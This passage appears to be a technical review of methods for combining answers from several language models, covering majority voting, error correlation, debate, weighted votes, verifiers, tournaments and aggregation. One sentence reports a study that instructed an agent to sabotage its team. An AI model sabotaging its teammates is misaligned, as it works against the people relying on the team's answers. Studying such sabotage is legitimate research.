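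Newer models show a similar pattern. Among 15 models, Chen found that errors on MMLU-Pro had an average correlation of 0.40 within a model family and 0.38 between families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of which of two replies is better. Their errors had a correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different providers, but only 0.07 between a frontier model and an open one. A strong model's errors may therefore be least correlated with those of a less accurate model.

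Shared errors reduce accuracy even more when a team averages numerical estimates, because they carry over directly into the average. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates of unknown quantities. The errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 estimates from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. The errors in repeated estimates from one model had a correlation of 0.91, so 30 of those were worth 1.1 independent ones.

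### Four models against 32 samples

The largest reported gain from mixing models is in *LLMs as a Jury* (Ning Liu, 2026). A vote over one answer each from Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 scored 70.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 43.3% for a vote over 32 samples from Qwen3-235B, a difference of eight of the 30 problems. Part of the gain could come from adding better models, but different models also beat repeated samples by 12.5 to 16.7 points when Liu matched the number of votes and the members' accuracy.

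The scores look too low. The four-model team scored 45.8% on MMLU-Pro, while Chen measured 85.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone on 200 questions from the same benchmark. Cut-off or misread answers could explain the gap. If so, some of the gain may come from other models supplying a readable answer when one model failed to finish.

Liu also derives how often all M models give the same wrong answer, an error that no count of votes can reveal. Let a be the members' average accuracy, ρ the correlation between their errors, and s the probability that a wrong model gives the most tempting wrong answer. With k = 1/ρ − 1, the rate is

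sᴹ × (1 − a) × [((1 − a)k + 1)/(k + 1)] × … × [((1 − a)k + M − 1)/(k + M − 1)].

The factors after sᴹ give the probability that every model is wrong. For three models with a = 0.7 and ρ = 0.5, this probability is 15%, compared with 2.7% for independent models. All three agree on the same wrong answer for 7.7% of questions if s is 0.8, and for 1.9% if s is 0.5. The measured rate of such agreement among four models was zero on AIME, 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro.

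### Crowds that agree on falsehoods

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) pooled 25 answers from each of five open models from the Gemma, GPT-oss and Qwen families, ranging from 4 to 235 billion parameters. The 125 votes per question brought no consistent gain over a single answer. The tests covered facts, common sense, expert knowledge and forecasts of events after the models' training. Every method scored about 50% on the forecasts.

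All of these questions had two options. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call this the most favourable setting for voting, but with only one wrong answer available, all the models that err choose the same one. The 35 expert questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers screened out questions that leading models could already answer. Single models scored between 10% and 28% on them, and voting tends to make scores that low worse. These tests therefore show that a team of different models can fail, but not how well it does on ordinary questions with many possible answers.

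The results on MATH are more informative because the models could have given many different wrong answers. When several models failed on the same problem, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

In another experiment, the models received 10,000 strings of random characters and had to choose A, B, C or D after each, so knowledge could not help them. Some pairs agreed more often than chance, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The scale corrects for a model's overall tendency to choose one letter more often, so these models must have responded to the strings in similar ways.

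### Different models, personas and temperatures

The agents in a team can also share one model but differ in prompt, persona (an instruction such as "You are an expert mathematician") or temperature. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared these choices using Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B on seven benchmarks. The table gives average results for voting in teams of 2 to 16 agents.

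| What differs between agents | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Accuracy at that size | Best accuracy at any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 65.3% | 65.5% |
| Persona | 8 | 65.4% | 66.0% |
| Model | 4 | 67.3% | 71.5% |
| Model and persona | 2 | 67.7% | 76.9% |

Yang, Qu and colleagues conclude that two diverse agents can match 16 identical ones. Combining votes cannot explain this result, because if a coin flip settles ties, a vote of two is only as accurate as its members are on average, however diverse they are. The pair's score of 67.7% must come from the models and personas chosen, or from a tie-breaking rule that favoured the better agent.

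The larger teams provide better evidence. Mixing models raised the best score by 6 points over the average of the three same-model teams. This fairly tests whether mixing beats picking one of the three models at random, but it does not show that the mixed team beats the best of them.

Personas raised the accuracy of single-model teams by only half a point, but that of mixed teams by about 5 points. Some of this gain probably came from better prompting. In a separate comparison of mixed teams, personas raised the accuracy of a vote between just two agents from 68.1% to 72.5%, which also suggests that they improved individual answers. In Choi and colleagues' tests of role-playing agents, the accuracy of the vote on GSM8K barely changed.

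Changing the sampling temperature had even less effect. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that raising it from 0.7 to 1.0 changed a model's most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

To measure diversity without knowing the correct answers, Yang, Qu and colleagues propose a number called K*. A separate model turns each agent's response into a vector, so that similar texts point in similar directions. The cosine similarities between all pairs form a matrix, which they divide by the number of agents. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are its eigenvalues, then

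K* = 2^(−Σ λᵢ log₂ λᵢ).

For two responses with similarity c, the eigenvalues are (1 + c)/2 and (1 − c)/2. K* is 1 if the responses are identical, 2 if they are unrelated, and 1.22 if c is 0.9.

K* generally rose with accuracy, but it is a poor guide to which kind of diversity helps. On ARC, a set of school science questions, using personas raised K* from 1.20 to 1.35 but raised the vote's accuracy by only 0.2 points. Using different models raised K* less, to 1.25, but raised accuracy by 2.5 points. Two agents can explain the same mistake in very different words, which raises K* without helping the vote.

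### When a weaker model costs more than it adds

Suppose two weaker models join a strong one, and the strong model's answer stands if all three differ. The vote then departs from the strong model only when the other two agree against it. The team beats the strong model if

P(strong model wrong, both others right) > P(strong model right, both others give the same wrong answer).

Suppose three models answer two-option questions independently, one with 90% accuracy and the other two with 80%. A majority vote corrects the strong model when it is wrong and both weaker models are right, which happens on 0.1 × 0.8² = 6.4% of questions. The vote replaces the strong model's correct answer with a wrong one when both weaker models are wrong, which happens on 0.9 × 0.2² = 3.6% of questions. The vote therefore scores 92.8%, compared with 90% for the strong model alone. If the weaker models are 75% accurate,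 the vote only matches the strong model. If they are 70% accurate, the vote scores 86.8%, and the strong model does better alone.

Weaker models help a strong model less when they tend to make the same errors. Suppose a strong model with 90% accuracy votes with two weaker models on two-option questions. Each weaker model is 80% accurate overall but only 50% accurate on questions that the strong model gets wrong. If their errors are otherwise independent, the weaker models correct the strong model on 2.5% of questions and outvote it when it is right on another 2.5%, so the vote is no more accurate than the strong model alone. Adding answer options usually makes weaker models less harmful, because they are less likely to agree on the same wrong answer.

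The best team depends on how correlated the models' errors are, as well as how accurate each model is. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that if errors are independent, the best team of a given size consists of the most accurate models. If errors are correlated, a team of less accurate but more varied models can do better.

Early work put more emphasis on using different models. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) reported that using several different models consistently gave better results than using one. In mixture-of-agents, a model combines the answers, so weaker answers do harm only if they mislead that model.

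*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with six open models and added a team whose six answers all came from the best of them, WizardLM-2-8x22B. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares replies with those of GPT-4, the mixed team won 59.1% of comparisons and the single-model team won 65.7%. WizardLM alone won 53.1%, and the other five models each won between 25% and 44%, so the mixed team's variety came from including much weaker answers.

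Across more than 70 combinations of three specialized models and several temperatures, teams did better when their members were more accurate or more diverse, but accuracy mattered more. A rise of one standard deviation in the members' average accuracy was associated with a gain of 2.6 to 4.7 points, depending on the benchmark, compared with 1.4 to 2.8 points for a rise of one standard deviation in diversity.

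Li, Lin and colleagues also added a second model after combining 30 answers from Qwen2-7B on MMLU. Adding Llama 3.1 8B, which is about as accurate as Qwen2-7B on that benchmark, raised accuracy by about 2 points. Adding DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which is about 5 points weaker, lowered it by more than 1.5 points. Mixing models of similar accuracy did not always beat using one model, though. With six answers in total, three from each of Qwen and Llama gave 70.7%, compared with 71.3% for Llama alone and 69.0% for Qwen alone.

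Plain votes can also score below the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. Their vote scored 84.3%, while the best model scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

A mixed team is most likely to beat repeated samples from the best model when the models are about equally accurate and fail on different questions. Repeated samples are likely to do better when the other models are clearly weaker or share the best model's errors. Chen's results fit this pattern. Combining models rarely beat the best one, but a varied team beat a more correlated team of matched quality. Using only the best model also requires knowing which one it is, so a mixed team may be safer for a new kind of question.

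### Debate between strong and weak models

Debate could in principle keep weaker members from making a team less accurate, if stronger agents persuaded them. *ReConcile* (2023) gave early support for this. ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 discussed each question, stated their confidence, and then took a vote weighted by that confidence. The method beat earlier debate protocols on reasoning benchmarks, and using different models contributed more than any other component.

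In later tests, weak agents often misled strong ones. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran two-round debates in teams of three, using GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B. The table gives the accuracy of a vote before and after the debate, averaged over five runs of 100 questions.

| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4o-mini, alone | 74.8% | 82.6% | 93.2% |
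| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0% | 82.6 → 81.0% | 93.6 → 94.6% |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4% | 65.0 → 68.0% | 88.4 → 92.8% |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4% | 82.8 → 80.8% | 93.4 → 93.0% |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4% | 65.8 → 58.8% | 90.2 → 87.8% |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2% | 51.8 → 43.6% | 82.6 → 75.8% |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8% | 40.0 → 28.0% | 61.0 → 64.8% |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4% | 57.8 → 63.4% | 86.8 → 90.2% |

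Debate lowered the accuracy of the majority vote in 15 of the 21 cases. Only one debating team, two GPT agents with one Llama agent on GSM8K, scored higher than its best member working alone, and its lead of 1.4 points is within the margin of error.

A single agent built on a different model could raise or lower its teammates' accuracy. On GSM8K, debating with one GPT agent raised the accuracy of two Llama agents almost to the GPT agent's own level. Two Llama agents lost 6.8 points when they debated with one Mistral agent, which solved only 34% of the problems alone. Three Llama agents also lost 3.4 points when they debated each other, so the Mistral agent accounts for about half of the 6.8-point loss.

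The answer format also affected the votes before debate. Adding two Mistral agents to the vote lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 82.6% to 65.8% on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, but only from 93.2% to 90.2% on GSM8K. Mistral was about equally inaccurate on both, but the two agents' wrong numbers on GSM8K probably seldom matched, so GPT's answer won as long as ties went to GPT.

Agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues told agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer, but the agents abandoned correct answers no less often.

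Other mixed debates had similar results. In *M3MAD-Bench*, teams of different 7- to 8-billion-parameter models only occasionally beat the best same-model team. In *SLMJury* (2026), small Qwen models debated whether given answers were correct, and the best mixed team scored 84.5%, compared with 87.8% for its strongest member alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates between models from different families added variety but did not clearly improve accuracy.

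Teams that include stronger models still do worse than their best member. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of four models of differing strength, drawn from a pool that ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. After four rounds of open discussion and a vote, the teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member, depending on the benchmark. These percentages are relative, so a 10% shortfall means that a team scores 72% when its best member scores 80%.

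Telling the agents which of them had the most expertise on a question did not close the gap. They tended to compromise between the expert's view and the others', especially in larger teams. Compromising also limited the damage when Pappu and colleagues instructed one agent to sabotage the team.

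## Other ways to choose among the answers

A majority vote uses only the number of agents that gave each answer. Other rules also use which agents gave an answer, how they reasoned, or whether the answer passes a check, so a correct answer can win with few votes. To raise the limit on accuracy, a rule has to favour correct answers on questions where the most common answer is wrong. A rule that picks the same answers as the vote on those questions can at best reach the same limit with fewer samples.

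| Method | Reads | Returns | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote | Each agent's answer and estimated accuracy | The answer with the most weight | Agents share errors or the weights are wrong |
| Delegation | Answers, their consistency and their reasoning | The answer with the most votes after agents pass votes on | The model is more consistent when it is wrong |
| Overruling classifier | The answers and a record of the debate | The majority or the minority answer | A wrong minority argues like a correct one |
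| Verifier | Each answer, usually on its own | An accepted or top-scoring answer | It accepts wrong answers |
| Tournament | Answers in pairs | The winner | Comparisons favour a wrong answer |
| Aggregating model | Several answers together | A newly written answer | All the answers it reads are wrong |

Only an aggregating model can return a correct answer that no agent gave. Coverage limits all the other methods.

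### Weighting votes by accuracy

Suppose three models, each 60% accurate, answer A on a two-option question, and two models, each 80% accurate, answer B. A majority vote returns A. If the models err independently, each vote multiplies the odds of its answer by x/(1 − x), where x is the model's accuracy. The votes for A give a factor of 1.5³ ≈ 3.4 and the votes for B give 4² = 16, so B is correct with probability 83%.

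Taking logarithms turns this product into a weighted vote. For K options, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that the best weight for a model with accuracy x is

w = log[(K − 1)x / (1 − x)].

The number of options can change the winner. With four options, the same votes give 4.5³ = 91 for A and 12² = 144 for B, so B still wins. With ten options, A wins by 2,460 to 1,296, because three independent models would rarely all pick the same one of nine wrong options.

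If all the agents are equally accurate, their weights are equal and the majority vote is already the best rule, so these weights cannot help with repeated samples from one model or raise the modal ceiling. In a mixed team, they limit the harm from weaker members. In the earlier example of a 90% accurate model voting with two 70% accurate models on two-option questions, the majority scored 86.8%. The strong model's vote multiplies the odds of its answer by 9, while the two weaker votes together multiply the odds of theirs by only 5.4, so the weighted vote always follows the strong model and scores 90%. To beat its best member, a weighted team needs other members whose combined weight exceeds that member's.

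A system without an answer key can estimate the weights from how often the models agree. Suppose three independent models are 90%, 80% and 60% accurate on two-option questions. The first and second agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. For two models with accuracies x and y,

2 × agreement − 1 = (2x − 1)(2y − 1).

The three agreement rates give 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. For the first model, (2x − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, so x = 0.9 if the model does better than chance. But if two models make the same mistakes, this calculation treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy and gives them too much weight.

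Ai and colleagues fit accuracies to agreement rates in this way. They also propose a rule that uses the agreement rates directly and reverses an older method for human crowds. In the older method, people predict one another's answers, and the method picks the answer that gets more votes than those predictions imply. For language models, the predictions are frequencies, such as how often model 1 answers A when model 2 answers B. The reversed rule calculates the expected votes from the answers that the other models did not give.

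Suppose two models that are always right answer A and two that guess at random answer B. If either of the accurate models had answered B, the other would have too, so the reversed rule uses each to predict B for the other. Any prediction involving a guesser is 50–50. Averaging the predictions for each model and adding the averages gives 1.67 expected votes for A and 2.33 for B. Each answer received two votes, so A did better than expected and wins. With these four models, the reversed rule is always correct, while a majority vote with random tie-breaking is correct 7/8 of the time. The general proof covers only the expected margin of the correct answer, and a larger expected margin does not always mean higher accuracy.

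Tests of the rules first used four models, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4, and then eight, adding a weaker model from each family. On UltraFeedback, the models choose the better of two replies, and on ARMMAN, they predict which women will drop out of a telephone health programme for mothers.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Vote of 4 | Reversed rule, 4 | Estimated weights, 4 | Vote of 8 | Estimated weights, 8 |
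|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 73.1% | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 70.2% | 72.4% |
| MMLU | 91.0% | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 87.2% | 88.5% |
| ARMMAN | 85.3% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 84.4% | 85.1% |

Voting with estimated weights beat majority voting in every comparison, by 0.5 to 2.2 points. Doubling the number of agents lowered accuracy under both rules. If the agents' errors were independent and the weights were correct, extra votes could not lower the accuracy of weighted voting, so shared errors or poorly estimated weights probably explain the loss.

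### Passing votes to agents with similar reasoning

Copies of one model have the same average accuracy, so any weights on their votes have to come from the individual answers. One option is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) found that this did not work for Qwen3-1.7B on MMLU-Pro. Of all votes, 35.4% were correct, compared with only 32.1% of the quarter with the highest self-reported confidence. Consistency among samples was a much better guide. When each vote came from a group of eight samples, 58.6% of votes were correct in the quarter of groups whose samples agreed most.

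Their method, delegation, uses this consistency. It divides 128 samples into 16 groups, and each group votes for its most common answer. A group keeps a larger share of its vote if its samples agree, and passes the rest to groups with similar reasoning. Those groups keep part of what they receive and pass on the remainder, until every vote has settled on an answer. The method measures similarity by comparing vector representations of the reasoning text, after subtracting the average vector for that question.

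Suppose that k groups choose answer A, a minority of m groups choose B, and n = k + m. Let r be the ratio of the vote that a group passes on to the vote it keeps, and let λ be the share of passed votes that goes to the other side. If all the groups on each side behave alike, B wins when

n × (r_A × λ_A − r_B × λ_B) > k − m.

On one philosophy question, ten groups chose a wrong answer and six chose the correct one. The ten used unrelated arguments, while the six reasoned alike. The majority passed on 2.49 times as much as it kept, with 53.4% of that going to the minority. The minority passed on 2.06 times as much as it kept, with 48.1% of that going to the majority. The left side of the inequality is therefore 5.4 and the right side is 4, so the minority wins. The full calculation gives it 8.9 votes to the majority's 7.1.

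If the number of groups grows and these proportions stay the same, both sides of the inequality grow by the same factor, so the winner does not change. Delegation therefore has its own limit, which can be higher or lower than the modal ceiling. It is lower if the model tends to be more consistent when it is wrong. On an engineering question, seven groups chose the correct answer and seven chose a wrong one, and the wrong answer won because its groups were more consistent.

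Across 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions, delegation scored 42.2% and the majority vote of the 16 groups scored 40.7%. Delegation was right and the vote wrong on 366 contested questions, and the reverse held on 185. But Sakai and colleagues counted every tied vote as wrong, so the 366 can include ties while the 185 cannot. Delegation's advantage on questions where the vote did not tie is therefore less than two to one. A plain vote over all 128 samples would be a fairer comparison because it would rarely tie.

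### Deciding when to overrule the majority

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the majority vote as the default and trains a classifier to decide when to overrule it. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions from six benchmarks. After two rounds, they were split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone agent was correct on 175 of these. Across all 1,754 questions, the majority vote scored 74.3%, and choosing the correct side of every split would have raised this to 84.3%.

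The classifier is a set of decision trees with 22 inputs, including how often each agent changed its answer, how many endorsements each side received, whether the minority introduced new arguments, and GPT-4o's ratings of the reasoning. The classifier overrules the majority if the estimated probability that the minority is correct exceeds a threshold.

| Decision rule | Helpful reversals | Harmful reversals | Change in accuracy |
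|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

GPT-4o was better than chance at finding correct minorities. 43% of its reversals were right, compared with 25.5% of minorities in general. But reversals raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right. The classifier raised accuracy by making fewer reversals, although it missed 136 of the 175 correct minorities.

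The 1.7-point gain is probably an overestimate. He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions on which they reported the results. The best single threshold for all six benchmarks gave a gain of 1.1 points. Eleven of the 39 helpful reversals also came from GSM8K, where the majority scored only 70.8%. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 93.2% on that benchmark in Wynn and colleagues' tests, so the two studies must have used different questions or read the answers differently. The method also needs debates with known answers for training.

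### Verifiers

With a perfect verifier, a system returns a correct answer whenever one appears among the samples, so accuracy equals coverage. If each sample is correct with probability p, the accuracy with n samples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.05, this is 5% with one sample, 64.2% with 20 and 99.4% with 100.

Now suppose that the verifier accepts every correct answer but also accepts a fraction f of wrong ones, and the system returns the first answer that passes. The verifier accepts a sample with probability a = p + f(1 − p), and an accepted answer is correct with probability p/a. The accuracy with n samples is then

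(p/a) × [1 − (1 − a)ⁿ].

| Wrong answers accepted | 1 sample | 20 samples | 100 samples | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 64.2% | 99.4% | 100% |
| 1% | 5.0% | 59.4% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| 10% | 5.0% | 33.0% | 34.5% | 34.5% |

Wrong answers are 19 times as common as correct ones here, so even a 1% error rate matters. Requiring an answer to pass two independent checks would reduce a 10% error rate to 1% and raise the limit on accuracy from 34.5% to 84.0%. A second check doesn't help if it passes the same wrong answers as the first.

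Accuracy can fall with more samples if the system returns the highest-scoring answer. Suppose one sample in 1,000 is a wrong answer that scores higher than any correct one. The chance of drawing at least one such answer is 1% with 10 samples and 63% with 1,000.

Some tasks have reliable checkers. Bay and Yearick give the examples of a proof assistant for proofs and a test suite for programs, though a wrong program can still pass a finite set of tests. For most other questions, the checker is a model.

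A model that scores answers can be less reliable than a vote. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) used AceMath-72B, a reward model for mathematics, to choose among eight answers from Qwen3-1.7B. On AIME 2024, the reward model's choice was correct 56.6% of the time and the majority vote 67.9%. When they turned off Qwen3-1.7B's extended reasoning, the reward model did better, at 26.3% to the vote's 18.1%. The reward model helped when correct answers were too rare to win a vote.

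### Errors that repeated checking does not remove

A model can also score its own answers, and repeating the evaluation removes some of its errors. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, separate these from the errors that remain. Let q be the probability that a wrong answer scores at least as high as a correct one. They write

q = q² + q(1 − q).

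The error in a model's rankings has two terms, squared bias and variance. Squared bias stays high when the model consistently prefers the wrong answer, and variance is large when the ranking changes from one evaluation to the next. Suppose a model misranks one pair of answers 30% of the time and another pair 70% of the time. Averaging many scores will usually rank the first pair correctly and the second pair wrongly. This removes the variance, but the average error across the two pairs is still 50%.

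The experiments used Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B on competition mathematics, programming and puzzles, with 128 answers per problem. Variance generally fell as the models repeated their evaluations, but bias levelled off after an initial drop. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that, with unlimited evaluations, bias would account for 91% to 99% of the ranking error.

The same paper also proposes SCORPIO, in which the model scores answers together in random groups of four, then repeats this with new groups and averages each answer's scores. Scoring answers side by side helped the model tell them apart. On mathematics and puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than the strongest alternative's. Its accuracy still levelled off, on average 14.3 points below coverage.

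Stronger models also solve more tasks when given several attempts instead of one. On Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of agent tasks, coverage with five attempts was 13.0 points above single-attempt accuracy for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points above it for Claude Fable 5.1. With an existing pairwise self-evaluation method, the gap between coverage and the accuracy of the selected answer grew with the number of candidates.

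### Pairwise tournaments

Comparing two answers can be easier than judging one, because an error may stand out next to correct working. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in a knockout tournament. A model writes N candidate solutions, which are paired at random. A model then compares each pair K times, and the solution it prefers more often advances to the next round.

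The guarantee has two assumptions. The model must produce a correct solution with some probability p above zero. When it compares any correct solution with any wrong one, it must also prefer the correct one with probability at least c, where c is above one half. The probability that the tournament returns a wrong answer is then at most

(1 − p)ᴺ + ⌈log₂ N⌉ × exp(−2K(c − 0.5)²).

The first term is the chance that none of the candidates is correct. If at least one is correct, it plays at most log₂ N matches (rounded up), and the second term bounds the chance that it loses one of them to a wrong solution. With p = 0.05, c = 0.8, 64 candidates and 32 comparisons per match, the bound is 0.038 + 0.019 ≈ 0.056. The tournament succeeds at least 94% of the time, although a single solution is correct only 5% of the time. It takes about 2,100 model calls, 64 to write the solutions and the rest to compare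 them.

Adding candidates is enough even with one comparison per match. Suppose that a fraction p of the solutions in some round are correct and that the model picks the correct solution in a mixed pair with probability c. A winner is correct if both solutions were correct, or if one was and the model picked it, so the next round's fraction is

p² + 2p(1 − p)c = p + (2c − 1)(p − p²).

With c = 0.8, the fraction rises from 5% to 54% after six rounds (64 candidates) and to 96% after ten rounds (1,024 candidates).

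If, on some question, the model usually prefers an incorrect solution to a correct one, so that c is below one half, adding candidates makes the tournament less accurate. By the same formula, with c = 0.4 and 60% of the candidates correct, it returns a correct solution 55% of the time with two candidates and 31% with 64. A majority vote with enough samples would almost certainly be right. Repeating each comparison makes the tournament even less accurate, because the model's wrong preference wins more often.

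A league version can work even when wrong solutions tend to beat correct ones in some pairs. Each solution is compared with several others, and the program returns the one with the highest average win rate. The guarantee requires only that some correct solutions have a higher average win rate than every wrong one, so the method still fails if one wrong solution is unusually convincing.

In the knockout version, a team of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-72B scored 45% on GPQA with one candidate and 55% with 64. QwQ-32B improved from 60% to 72% on the Diamond subset with 16 candidates. The mixed team did better with an eight-candidate tournament, which uses at most 40 calls, than with a majority vote over 64 samples. Llama 3.1 alone did not consistently do better with the tournament than with a vote.

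Accuracy levelled off because some questions did not meet the assumptions. Chen, Pan and colleagues selected questions on which the mixed team had produced both correct and wrong solutions and usually preferred the correct ones. In new trials on these questions, accuracy rose from 55% to about 80%. The models also compared solutions more successfully when they could check the reasoning. On MMLU-Pro engineering questions, adding candidates to the tournament improved results for both models and the mixed team, but on philosophy questions Llama 3.1 gained more than the other model or the mixed team.

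### Writing a new answer from several old ones

An aggregating model reads the question and several candidate solutions, then writes its own solution. In mixture-of-agents, several models do this in each layer, using the previous layer's answers, and one model writes the final answer. In the earlier comparison at equal compute, this was the only method still improving at the largest budget.

Aggregation resembles a round of debate, except that the aggregating call has no previous answer of its own to read and revise. This matters because *Who Convinced Whom?* found that agents favour an answer more when it is labelled as their own. Aggregation can also involve less reading. In each round of a full debate among 16 agents, every agent reads all 16 answers, including its own, which makes 256 readings. A single aggregating call reads the 16 answers once.

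A model that answers correctly after reading candidate solutions may have solved the problem from scratch instead of combining them. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) tested this by giving Qwen3-4B 60 competition mathematics problems, either with four candidate solutions or alone. The table groups the results by how many of the four candidates were correct.

| Correct candidates | Aggregation | Fresh solution | Majority vote |
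|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When only one candidate was correct, aggregation recovered many answers that a vote would have missed, though its lead over a fresh solution was not statistically significant. When two or more were correct, a vote did at least as well as aggregation and didn't need another model call. When none was correct, reading the candidates made the model less likely to solve the problem.

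Misleading arguments may not be the main cause of that loss. In a separate test, showing the model solutions to unrelated problems lowered its accuracy by 16.4 points compared with solving the problem afresh. The model wrote about 1,700 tokens when all four candidates were wrong, compared with 8,300 when it solved the problem afresh. Seeing finished solutions may have led it to stop working too soon.

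The model could combine partial results from wrong answers. In a test constructed to require this, two wrong candidates each contained one of the two numbers needed for a sum. Aggregating the candidates succeeded 76.7% of the time, while solving the problem from scratch never did. The test did not measure how often the model combines partial results on ordinary problems.

### Training a model to aggregate

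Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to aggregate eight solutions at a time, rewarding it only when its final answer was correct. The training data came from about 40,000 mathematics problems and included every set of solutions whose majority answer was wrong, along with a smaller number of sets whose majority answer was correct. HMMT is a university-run mathematics competition for high-school students. Each benchmark has 30 problems.

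| Method, with eight answers from Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 50.9% | 35.7% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| Majority vote | 67.9% | 45.9% | 29.0% | 26.7% |
| Aggregation without training | 63.6% | 44.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Aggregation with training | 70.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Coverage | 76.5% | 61.4% | 36.7% | 44.3% |

Without training, aggregation was no better than voting overall. With training, it beat voting on all four benchmarks, mainly on problems where the most common answer had few votes. The mix of training data was important. Training only on sets where the majority answer was wrong gave 64.2% on AIME 2024, and training on all available sets gave 66.2%, both below the majority vote.

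The trained model also improved more than voting did as the number of answers grew, although its training always used eight. On three of the four benchmarks, it did better with eight answers than voting did with 16. It could also combine answers from a stronger model, Qwen3-8B. With eight of those answers, it reached 53.0% accuracy on HMMT 2024, compared with 44.6% for voting.

In one AIME problem about the area of a triangle, all eight solutions were wrong, but the trained model worked out the right answer. Aggregation can therefore exceed coverage on individual problems, but its accuracy stayed below coverage in these averages.

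One model can learn both to solve problems and to aggregate solutions, and a version trained this way did nearly as well as a separate aggregator. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also trains a single model to generate solutions in parallel and combine them, and argues that the gain depends on how varied the solutions are.

### Repeating the aggregation

Recursive self-aggregation combines the candidates over several steps instead of all at once. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, start with N solutions from one model. At each step, the program draws N random sets of K solutions, and the model writes a new solution from each set. The N new solutions replace the old ones. After the last step, the program returns one of them at random.

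With 16 solutions and sets of four, the model reads 64 solutions per step, counting repeats, a quarter as many as in a full round of debate among 16 agents. The amount of text in each call depends on the set size K, so the number of solutions N can grow without filling the context window. No call includes the history of the process, and an earlier solution survives only if a new one reuses it.

A lone correct solution appears in about K of the next step's sets, however large N is. If the model always recognizes a correct solution, then with N = 16 and K = 4, one correct solution becomes about four after one step. If exactly four are correct, 73% of the next sets contain at least one of them, so about 12 solutions are correct after the following step. A correct solution needs more steps to spread through a larger population, because the number of correct solutions can grow at most about fourfold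 per step.

The table gives results for Qwen3-4B with 16 solutions, sets of four, and ten steps. The vote uses 160 independent answers, about as many as the recursive method generates, but the recursive method also has to read solutions.

| Benchmark | One answer | Vote over 160 | One aggregation | Recursive aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 43.9% | 68.3% | 56.5% | 73.2% |
| HMMT 2025 | 27.2% | 35.0% | 36.2% | 47.6% |
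| Puzzle games | 53.9% | 65.2% | 65.2% | 69.0% |
| SuperGPQA, graduate-level knowledge | 41.9% | 48.2% | 45.9% | 47.4% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 49.6% | not applicable | 51.9% | 56.7% |

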